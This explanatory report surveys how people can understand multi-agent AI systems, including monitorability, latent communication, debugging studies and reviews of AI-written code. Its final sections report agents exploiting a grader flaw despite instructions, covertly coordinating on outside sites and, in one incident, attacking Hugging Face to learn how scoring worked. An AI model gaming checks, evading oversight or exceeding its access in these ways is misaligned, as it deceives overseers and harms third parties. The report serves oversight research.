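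A second test looks for synergy between pairs of agents. As a check, Riedl repeated the calculation with redundancy defined as the smaller of *I*(*A*; *Y*) and *I*(*B*; *Y*), and described this choice as conservative. The equations imply the opposite, because a definition that overstates redundancy (*R*) also overstates synergy (*S*): *S* = *I*(*A*, *B*; *Y*) − *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*B*; *Y*) + *R*.

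Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. Agents received only the rules in the first condition, the rules and a personality in the second, and also an instruction to think about what other agents might do in the third. When Riedl combined the results of many groups, both tests showed synergy in all three conditions. When groups were tested individually, only about 3.5% had a significant score on the first test, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The method can therefore detect a small tendency across hundreds of groups, but an engineer could not use it to determine whether a particular group was coordinating.

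The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect on a third measure. In groups given this instruction, the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error, but not in the other two conditions. Even then, the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to those of the best pair. If this were true of other tasks, people could study agents two at a time without missing much.

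Win rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to do better (*p* = 0.014). Riedl obtained similar results with three other large models, but groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting. He studied only one game and did not compare the groups with a single agent.

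The calculation also becomes harder as groups grow. The number of terms rises from 4 for two agents to 18 for three and 166 for four, and Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable for six or more. Researchers can use summaries or examine small subsets, as Riedl did, but these methods may miss synergy that involves many agents at once.

Riedl and Rosas describe research that applied the same mathematics within a single language model, to the attention heads that combine information from different places in a text. Synergy between pairs of heads was concentrated in the middle layers, and disabling the most synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. These results fit Queloz and Beckmann's account of a model's output as the product of many interacting mechanisms.

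### What agents write privately

Statistics can show that agents' decisions fit together without showing why an agent made a particular decision. The most convenient place to look for a reason is the agent's chain of thought. Developers use "monitorability" to mean how well a reader or a monitoring program can tell from a model's chain of thought what the model is doing and why. OpenAI has said that monitorability declined for GPT-6 Astra.

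That statement is about a single model, and the effect on a group could be larger or smaller. Suppose a failure involves three agents, and each one's chain of thought has a 90% chance of revealing its part. If a person needs all three parts to explain the failure, the chance of having them is 0.9³, or 73%. If each agent's chance falls to 80%, the chance of having all three parts falls to 51%. But if any one part is enough to alert the person, the same drop lowers the chance of an alert only from 99.9% to 99.2%. These figures assume that the agents' omissions are independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model.

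Messages may also remain informative when private reasoning does not, because other agents need them to do their work. But if the Belford searcher had left its remark out of its chain of thought as well, nothing in the transcript would have given an engineer a reason to open the article, though she could still have found the problem there.

What workers write may also be misleading if an orchestrator is hidden from them. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages at fixed points, which the workers saw as updates to team policy. Agents could speak publicly, address particular colleagues, or write a private monologue that only the researcher could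 read.

In 180 of the study's 365 runs, the agents discussed how to respond to increasingly coercive demands from the management of a simulated residence. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 runs and none in 60.

Fukui calculated a "dissociation index" for the discussions. The index rises with the share of actions that are private monologue and with the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. When the agents also had a long list of ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator averaged 0.65 and groups with a visible leader averaged −0.34, a difference of about one standard deviation. The table shows the share of private monologue in the same runs.

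| Arrangement | Leader or orchestrator | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No leader | | 6.1% |

Someone who read only the public discussion would therefore miss much of what the hidden orchestrator wrote. Questioning the workers would not help much either, because a keyword search of their text found no sign that any had noticed the orchestrator.

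The claim that hidden orchestrators become "dissociated" is much less secure. The orchestrator's instructions said that the members could not directly see its statements, which is an obvious reason to speak less in public. The index is also an odd measure of harm because protective words raise it, yet the paper's title says that hidden orchestrators suppress protective behaviour. The study's "internal states" are words in a private channel, not numerical states of the model.

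Fukui also concludes that testing the agents' output would not reveal the problem, because the scoring program found that every group had caught at least one planted error. But the program searched for keywords, and it also recorded a hit in all 60 runs with no planted errors, so the 100% score is weak evidence that every group caught one. The agents probably noticed many of the errors, since they used more words related to them when they were present. The discussions and the reviews were also different tasks, so the study does not show disturbed reasoning and good work in the same run.

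All the main data come from one model working in English. Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting the discussions but before analysing any data, and did not predict the comparison between orchestrators and workers. He acknowledges that nobody has validated the keyword measures against human judgement.

### Passing internal states instead of text

Agents that exchange messages leave a record that people can read, even if it is incomplete. Latent communication lets developers remove this text while keeping the models and the task the same, so a single change both increases capability and reduces legibility.

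Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a method called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions. A language model normally uses a list of numbers, its hidden state, to choose the next token, and then reads that token as new input. In LatentMAS the model skips the token and reads a slightly adjusted version of the hidden state. It does this for up to 80 steps.
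2. Software copies the planner's key-value cache, which contains the numbers that each layer of the network has stored about everything the model has read and produced so far.
3. The critic begins with this cache, adds its own latent steps, and passes the enlarged cache to the refiner, which does the same for the solver.
4. The solver writes the answer in ordinary language.

LatentMAS needs no extra training. Cache-to-Cache (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) works between different models, whose internal states do not match. It trains a small network to convert one model's cache and merge it with the other's.

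| Method | Compared with | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Single agents and groups that exchange text | Up to 14.6% higher | 4 to 4.3 times as fast |
| Cache-to-Cache | A pair of models that exchange text | About 3.1% to 5.4% higher | 2.5 times as fast on average |

LatentMAS does not always improve accuracy. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it raised the accuracy of a group using Qwen3-4B from 96.4% to 98.6%. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the group that exchanged text scored slightly higher, at 99.1% compared with 98.8% for LatentMAS. Zou and colleagues calculate that latent reasoning could be 236 to 471 times as efficient as text, depending on the model. Their estimate rests on an assumption about how models represent information, and the measured gains in speed were about fourfold.

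Most of the time saved is time a model would have spent writing. In one test of Cache-to-Cache with two very small models, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for the first model to write an 80-token message. Using the cache, which required no written message, took 445 milliseconds in total.

A human reader loses that message. In the ARC-Easy test with Qwen3-4B, the group that exchanged text produced 2,420 tokens, while LatentMAS produced 581, all of them from the last agent. A person could read the question and the answer, but not the plan, the criticism or the revision. Most failure attribution methods would also have no text to analyze between the first agent's input and the last agent's output. When Zou and colleagues call the transfer "lossless", they are referring only to what the next agent receives.

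Researchers might be able to recover part of the text by applying the model's output layer to each latent step. This layer can turn any hidden state into a list of likely next tokens, which would show the words the model was closest to writing. The list would leave out the extra information that latent communication is meant to preserve. Zou and colleagues describe the latent steps as semantically meaningful, but a set of likely words may not form an account that a person could follow or check. A developer could instead have each agent write a summary for human readers, but this would give up much of the gain in speed. The next agent would also still be working from the cache, so the summary might omit whatever influenced that agent.

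Later work has focused on making the method more efficient. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a comparison of latent methods, lists the amount of data agents must send as the main limitation of LatentMAS. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) compresses the cache, and describes text as a lossy compression of an agent's internal state. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) and *SkillMem* (2026), only the final agent writes in ordinary language, as in LatentMAS. Some researchers discuss understanding between agents rather than human understanding. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system called ThoughtComm as offering formal proofs that agents can understand one another through internal states alone.

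The original tests of LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache used models with up to 14 billion parameters on benchmarks of short questions and programming problems. They do not show what larger models would gain on long tasks with many tools, where people may most need to read what happened.

Latent communication might have prevented the error about Belford. The searcher's cache would have included the newspaper article and the comparison of single months, so the lead agent could have considered them. But if the lead agent had still ranked Belford first, an engineer looking for the cause would have found no message from the searcher and no written remark about the month.

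## Studies of people who must understand what agents did

Researchers can also give people the record of a run and test what they can find, explain or repair. They have tested developers this way on failed multi-agent runs. Other experiments and workplace data compare how much people produce with AI help against how well they understand or check that work, but do not isolate the effect of using a group of agents.

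### A summary in three layers

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, then designed a diagnostic tool. All eight found it mentally demanding to work out what had happened in a run. Some took notes or reconstructed the agents' plans by hand. One pointed out that a failed action may not matter, because a later action can make up for it.

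The tool, also called DiLLS, presents a run at three levels:

- the activity, which shows each successive plan, its actions, and whether each action succeeded, failed or never started
- the action, which lists the operations the agents carried out for it and summarises their results
- the operation, which shows the original log

Much of the information in the upper levels comes from prompts that make the agents report on their own plans and progress.

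Twelve developers tested DiLLS on failed runs of Magentic-One, the hand-built team that also supplied the long logs in Who&When. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants. In one, the agents had to find a 2001 article and work out how many more of the questions in its first table were about dogs than about owners. Each developer diagnosed one run with DiLLS and a different run with a simpler interface that showed the log in chronological order. They had 20 minutes for each run, plus a short tutorial and 15 minutes of practice with DiLLS.

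| Measure | Log only | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures named per developer | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures that only one of three developers named | 50% | 17% |
| Failures that all three developers named | 20% | 58% |

The differences in failures named and in confidence were statistically significant. Developers named more failures in the 20 minutes allowed, but because the time was fixed, the study doesn't show how long they would have needed to reach the same diagnosis with each tool.

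The study also had no answer key, because Sheng and colleagues considered it difficult to establish a single correct diagnosis. Instead, they asked the developers to support each failure they named with evidence, and counted the failures. The developers named 44 with DiLLS and 27 with the log, but nobody determined how many were real or which ones had caused the wrong answers.

The higher agreement may come partly from the tool. If DiLLS marks an action as failed, three developers who see the mark will probably all name it, whether or not the mark is right. One developer did catch such a mistake. The agents had reported progress after changing their plan, but she opened the details and found that they had made none.

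In the planner's case, DiLLS might well have shown the Belford search as completed, since the searcher returned a figure and a link. A developer with 20 minutes would then have had little reason to open the underlying log. If researchers planted failures, they could count how many real failures people found, how many they missed and how many false ones they reported.

### Editing a message and running the agents again

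A developer who understands a failure should have a better chance of repairing it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets developers try a repair by going back to any message in a run, editing it and continuing from there. The tool saves each agent's state before every message, including details such as which web page the agent had open. It restores that state only approximately, and it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

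The researchers used two failed runs of Magentic-One on GAIA questions. One question asked how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The log for this run contained 71 messages and 6,368 words, and the other log contained 90 messages and 7,230 words. At the 240 words a minute assumed earlier, they would take about 27 and 30 minutes to read.

In the first part of the study, six people had 15 minutes per run to identify the errors. They used AGDebugger for one run and a version without resets or the conversation overview for the other. They typically read for about 10 minutes before trying any edits. Epperson and colleagues judged the error descriptions equally good with both versions, although five of the six people preferred the full tool. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality, but it shows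 that people can strongly prefer a tool without clearly diagnosing errors better with it.

In the second part, eight other people each had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They received a list of the errors the first group had found. Together they made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. They rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, but only two got the right answer. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Both edited messages near the beginning of the run.

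Most people therefore could not fix the problem in half an hour, even though they knew what had gone wrong. Some did not know enough about how the agents worked. For instance, they asked the web-browsing agent to visit three sites when it could carry out only one step per instruction. Participants were also often unsure whether an edit had done anything, partly because results varied randomly between runs and partly because the model may give more weight to earlier messages than to the edited one.

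Someone may understand a problem and still fail to repair it, because the agents may be unable to carry out even a correct instruction. A successful repair could also be luck. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask people to predict the effect of each edit and check the predictions over repeated runs. A person who correctly predicts that an edit will fail shows some understanding, even without repairing anything.

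Both studies used the same team of five agents, and neither varied the number of agents or the strength of the model. They show how developers coped with one system, but not whether the developers' task would get harder as the system became more capable.

### Confidence and the illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they can explain things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then write a step-by-step explanation of how each worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Ratings fell more for devices than for facts or procedures. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that one reason is that people can see many of a device's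 parts when it is in front of them, and may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

A good summary of a multi-agent run could have a similar effect. A developer using DiLLS can see every plan and its status, and can open the log. Developers rated their confidence about one point higher with DiLLS on a five-point scale, and some said this was because they could keep track of which parts of the run they had examined. That is a good reason to believe they had not overlooked part of the log, but a weaker reason to believe they had found the cause of the failure. They may have been right to feel more confident, since they also named more failures. But without an answer key, researchers cannot tell whether confidence rose by more than accuracy.

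Researchers therefore need to check a person's rating of their own understanding against something the person does. Suppose an engineer has studied the planner's run and rates her understanding at six out of seven. Researchers could close the tool, ask her to explain the error step by step, and then ask for a second rating. A lower second rating would suggest that she overestimated her understanding at first. But she might remain confident in a wrong explanation, so the researchers should also ask her to predict what would happen if something in the run were different.

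They could ask, for example, which town the system would choose if Belford's official table had loaded. If she understands that the 31% came from a substitute source, she should predict that the searcher would report 10% and the lead agent would rank Arden first. If she thinks the lead agent misread the figures, she might predict that it would still choose Belford. Researchers could then run the system with a working table and compare the result with her prediction. Her predictions would also need to be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that the system will always give the same answer as before.

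### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

Two experiments each measured output and understanding. Neither tested a multi-agent system, but both show how to measure output and understanding separately.

The first study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

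The researchers first ran four pilot studies. In two of them, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without these changes, the groups would have differed less than they appeared to.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*p* = 0.010), a difference of about 15 percentage points. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill people would most need to supervise AI-written code. Anthropic's account of the trial gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it, but its chart shows about 65% for the group without AI, which fits a 15-percentage-point difference better.

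The effect on output was less clear. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). All 26 people in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second, but this difference could also be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.11 on Fisher's exact test). The trial is good evidence that people using AI can produce working code while understanding it less well, but weak evidence that AI makes them much faster.

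The average also hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
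| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The first three groups average 33% on the quiz and the last three 69%, about the same as the average for people who worked without AI. So having an assistant write the code may not reduce understanding if the person then asks about it. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more skilled to begin with. Some of the groups are also very small. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask questions to find out whether asking helps.

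The people who worked without AI also rated their own learning higher, so here the ratings agreed with the quiz results. However, they gave these ratings after the quiz, which had just shown them what they did not know. Someone reviewing an agent's work usually takes no such test before deciding whether she understands it.

The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it does not show how much people would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because people would not have to think about what to ask. This is plausible, but an agent could also give people more time to study the code.

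Later work has drawn on the trial to argue for measuring learning separately from performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored substantially higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. But exams and assignments also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap cannot be attributed to AI. Shen and Tamkin avoided this problem by giving both groups the same tasks and quiz.

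### Correct solutions that are harder to check

In the second experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems and measured how well people could check the solutions (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to evaluate.

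They then tried to make the solutions easier to check by training two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, gives each one a score *v* from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Ideally, the verifier would give a score of 1 to every solution from an honest prover, all of which would be correct, and 0 to any incorrect solution that a similar model could write. Kirchner and colleagues call the first property completeness and the second soundness. Real models can only approximate them, so training alternates between the two models:

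1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a role at random. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The new solutions become examples for the next verifier.

Let *q* be 1 if a solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it does not, and let *v* be the verifier's score. The reward must always be higher for a solution that suits the role than for one that does not, and among solutions that suit the role, it must increase with *v*. A simple rule that meets both conditions is *q*(1 + *v*). With this rule, a helpful prover would get 1.9 for a correct solution with a score of 0.9, 1.2 for a correct solution with a score of 0.2, and nothing for an incorrect one. The rule therefore rewards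 a helpful prover for writing solutions that are clear to the verifier as well as correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | Lowest | High |
| Reward for correct answers only | Highest | Low |
| Helpful and sneaky roles | Between the two | High |

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". As training continued, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws grew more subtle. A solution that is easy to follow may therefore not be safe to trust, and the reader may not know which role the model was playing.

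This experiment shows that accuracy and ease of checking can move in opposite directions, and that the choice of reward affects both. It measured verification rather than comprehension. Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction and say that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

The problems were also short enough for one person to check, and one model wrote each solution. A similar experiment with groups of agents could reward some groups only for correct answers and others also for leaving a record that a weaker model could follow. People would have to diagnose failures from the records of both kinds of group, since a group might learn to write a clear final answer while the messages between its agents remained hard to understand.

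### Twice as many changes and less human review

Workplace data cover far more people than these experiments, but measure understanding much less directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the main version of the code per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the changes, according to the company's labels.

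| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |
| Changes that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer doubled, and the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. AI seems to have caused a good part of this growth. He and colleagues estimate its effect at about 1.5 times after accounting for company-wide trends, but the developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size is uncertain.

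Reviewers did roughly the same amount of detailed work after the target as before it, even though the share of changes with comments fell. Multiplying the rows of the table gives about eight changes with a human comment per active developer per month before the target and about nine afterwards. Over the same period, the number of changes that no other person reviewed rose from about two to 14. Most of the additional changes received either an approval without comment or no human review.

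Despite this, the usual signs of trouble did not increase much. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of unmerged changes rose from 9% to 15%. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

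A flat revert rate would not show that reviewers understood the code, even if quality had stayed the same, because automatic tests and AI reviewers can catch errors without any person knowing how the code works. The revert rate also includes only the problems that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Suppose 5 of 100 changes contain a serious error, and people notice and revert 2 of them. Later, the company merges 200 changes, 20 of which contain a serious error, and people notice and revert 4. The revert rate is still 2%, even though the error rate has doubled and the share of errors people catch has fallen from two-fifths to one-fifth.

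Developers can also correct a mistake with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Without records of what each fix was for, He and colleagues could not tell whether the developers were repairing new AI-written code or fixing old problems.

The fall in human review does not show that understanding declined either. A person may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and a developer may understand code well because she directed the AI that wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. They also cite a controlled experiment in which code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to maintain.

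Other data on code review show a similar pattern, but the averages can mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses review as an indirect measure of human attention in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors may account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also studied open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Changes by people who owned little of the existing code were approved faster than those by core members, although newcomers have had less opportunity to learn how the code works.

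None of these records includes a test of what a reviewer knew. A company could add one by asking the reviewers of a small random sample of merged changes to predict, without AI help, what the code would do with a new input and which other parts of the program would break if someone removed it. Running the program would show whether the answers were right. If the company had done this before setting its target and again in April 2026, it would know whether its developers still understood the code they approved.

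## Large agent groups observed at work and after an incident

A group of 100 or more agents can produce more text than anyone will read. Researchers have described several such groups, some during useful work and others after the agents did something nobody had intended. These cases show what people learned about the groups, which records they needed, and whether they learned it in time to act.

### More results than two people could review

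Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe letting groups of agents do research with almost no direction. They gave ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result.

Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, and they suspect that they lack both the time and the ability to judge whether some of the results can be trusted.

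They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a proof assistant (a program that checks every logical step) had confirmed several results. This is encouraging, but the unchecked results could contain more errors if they started with the ones that were easiest to check.

They had difficulty with what the agents produced, but they could at least assume that the agents were doing the research they had asked for. In a study at Google DeepMind, some agents stopped doing the task while the group's score kept rising.

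### A flaw in the grader

Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* in September 2026. Clark (2026) quotes from it at length in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds details. To see how a large group collaborates, the researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Some of the conjectures were simple, and others were unsolved.

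The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and read a shared library. Whenever the grading program accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. The agents' instructions prohibited any attempt to bypass the grading program.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:18 | The run begins |
| 12:15 | The agents have solved 37 problems, and an agent called prover-theta finds a flaw in the grader |
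| 12:43 | The grader has accepted answers to the other 34 problems |

The flaw let an agent turn a difficult conjecture into a trivially true statement that the grader still accepted. The DeepMind researchers say the method spread through the group in 27 minutes. If all 34 later answers relied on it, the group had really solved 52% of the problems, although it scored 100%.

A person could have suspected this from the score alone. The agents solved a problem about every 92 seconds before prover-theta's discovery and "solved" one about every 48 seconds afterwards. The remaining problems should have been harder, so the pace should have fallen.

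The researchers sorted the agents into four groups according to how they behaved.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it, and warned other agents or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed it |

These labels simplify what some agents did. At least two of the converts also reported the flaw and suggested repairs, so someone who read only the complaints would have mistaken them for honest agents.

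The rules of the run help explain why some agents changed their minds. Each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted answer, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to an agent that was cheating. One agent that changed its mind had seen the grader accept other agents' false proofs without consequences, and concluded that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff". The agent's account of its motives may be incomplete, but the incentive to cheat is also clear from the rules.

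Another agent, prover-phi, wrote that the organisers had included the open problems to test whether agents would cheat. The Next Web calls this guess correct, but also reports that nobody had set out to test for cheating. If the second statement is right, prover-phi refused to cheat but misunderstood the experiment, and anyone who relied on its explanation would have misunderstood it too.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke. The shares in the table, however, come from a single run.

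### Complaints that nobody read in time

The DeepMind researchers could reconstruct what happened because the agents did so much of it in recorded channels. Prover-theta had saved its discovery in its own memory as a breakthrough. The library held the false proofs, and other agents copied the method from there into their reference files. Someone reading these records could trace the flaw from one agent to the next and see which agents had objected.

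Some of the agents explained the problem correctly during the run. Prover-beta examined the library, worked out that the proofs were false and warned three other agents. Prover-rho ran its own test and confirmed the flaw, but did not exploit it. It then posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left the run.

Agents sent their formal complaints through a feedback channel they believed led to the organisers. Nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints only afterwards. The agents also had no way to dispute proofs or remove them from the library, so the whistleblowers could not stop the others themselves.

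The process was therefore easy to understand, but nobody was reading the records. Of the 100 agents, 24 were whistleblowers, so a person who opened the records of ten random agents at the end of the run would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one objection. But to intervene, they would have had to look within the 27 minutes between the discovery and the last false answer. A monitor that checked the feedback channel every hour could easily have missed the whole episode.

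The researchers conclude that developers should give agents open channels and monitor them. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, they argue that removing legitimate channels only encourages agents to set up "unmonitored back-channels". Developers could repair this grader, but the researchers expect agents to keep finding new flaws faster than people can fix them. They would prefer rules that let agents challenge one another's work, with penalties that increase for repeated offences.

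The study supports the claim that open channels make events easier to reconstruct. It is weaker evidence that closing the channels would not have reduced the cheating, because the published accounts describe no comparison with agents that lacked such channels. Without the library, most of the exploiters might never have learned about the flaw. But prover-theta could still have used the flaw on many problems by itself, and no other agent could have seen the false proofs and objected. Running the same agents with the same faulty grader but no library would show how much the library helped the agents that cheated and how much it helped those that objected.

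### Messages without the agents' reasoning

Another group of agents communicated on a website that anyone could read. Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents left on a little-used German wiki while working on a web research task. The agents identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI, which has since acknowledged the incident. Clark dates the incident to mid-June 2026.

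The outside researchers who found the posts recovered nearly all of them, including some from deleted pages. They concluded that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task and intended them to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway, then asked one another for answers and pooled their results.

The researchers could not determine whether the task was part of training or testing. From a nearly complete set of messages, they could establish what the agents did for one another but could only guess why. They had no access to the agents' chains of thought, which they expected would reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy.

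### The July 2026 incident

Investigators of a larger incident a few weeks later had both kinds of record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

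OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice that its agents were communicating. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage in an internal software service. OpenAI paused some of its tests, closed a security hole and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*, which summarises OpenAI's report, staff did not spot the agents' message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the next day.

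The repair was reasonable for a software fault. But the people making it did not know what the agents had been using the service for, so they had little reason to look for other ways agents might do the same thing.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let the three examine the incident at its offices for six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

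The investigators' main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take a person more than 30 years of full-time work to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to another multi-agent system, in which agents running GPT-5.6 Sol often directed further agents.

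Their understanding changed a great deal from one visit to the next.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity covered | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate | The main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
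| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | The order of events and the large projects that agents worked on together |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, so they were a poor guide to what the other agents had been doing. For the third visit, it searched for every transcript that mentioned the main message board. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, including some the investigators already had.

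The investigators wrote a draft after each visit. After the first two visits, they could tell a plausible story, but they knew it might leave out important events. Much of their later progress came from better access to the records, which did not depend on how capable the agents were. A complete, searchable archive kept from the start could have saved them several weeks.

### Tracing messages to their authors

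The investigators needed an agent's transcript to find out why it wrote a message, and the transcripts of the agents that read the message to find out what effect it had. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the related point that being able to monitor each agent does not guarantee being able to monitor the group.

The search for access to Hugging Face shows why these connections matter. On 9 July, one agent asked on the board whether anyone had login details for the site, and the next day a second agent found some. The investigators think a third agent probably gave the second agent the job, because the second agent's chain of thought mentions that it must report to the third. From the messages alone, it seems to have been answering the first agent. The investigators could not confirm the third agent's role because they added this detail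 to their report after leaving OpenAI's offices, where the transcripts were.

The agents were sometimes wrong about their own part in events. The agent that started the main board apparently believed many others had discovered the same way of communicating at the same time, and did not fully understand that its own messages had inspired them. Another noticed messages it had written but did not remember sending, because a reset had returned it to an earlier state. If interviewed, either agent would have given a sincere but mistaken account.

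The investigators also used tracing to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered:

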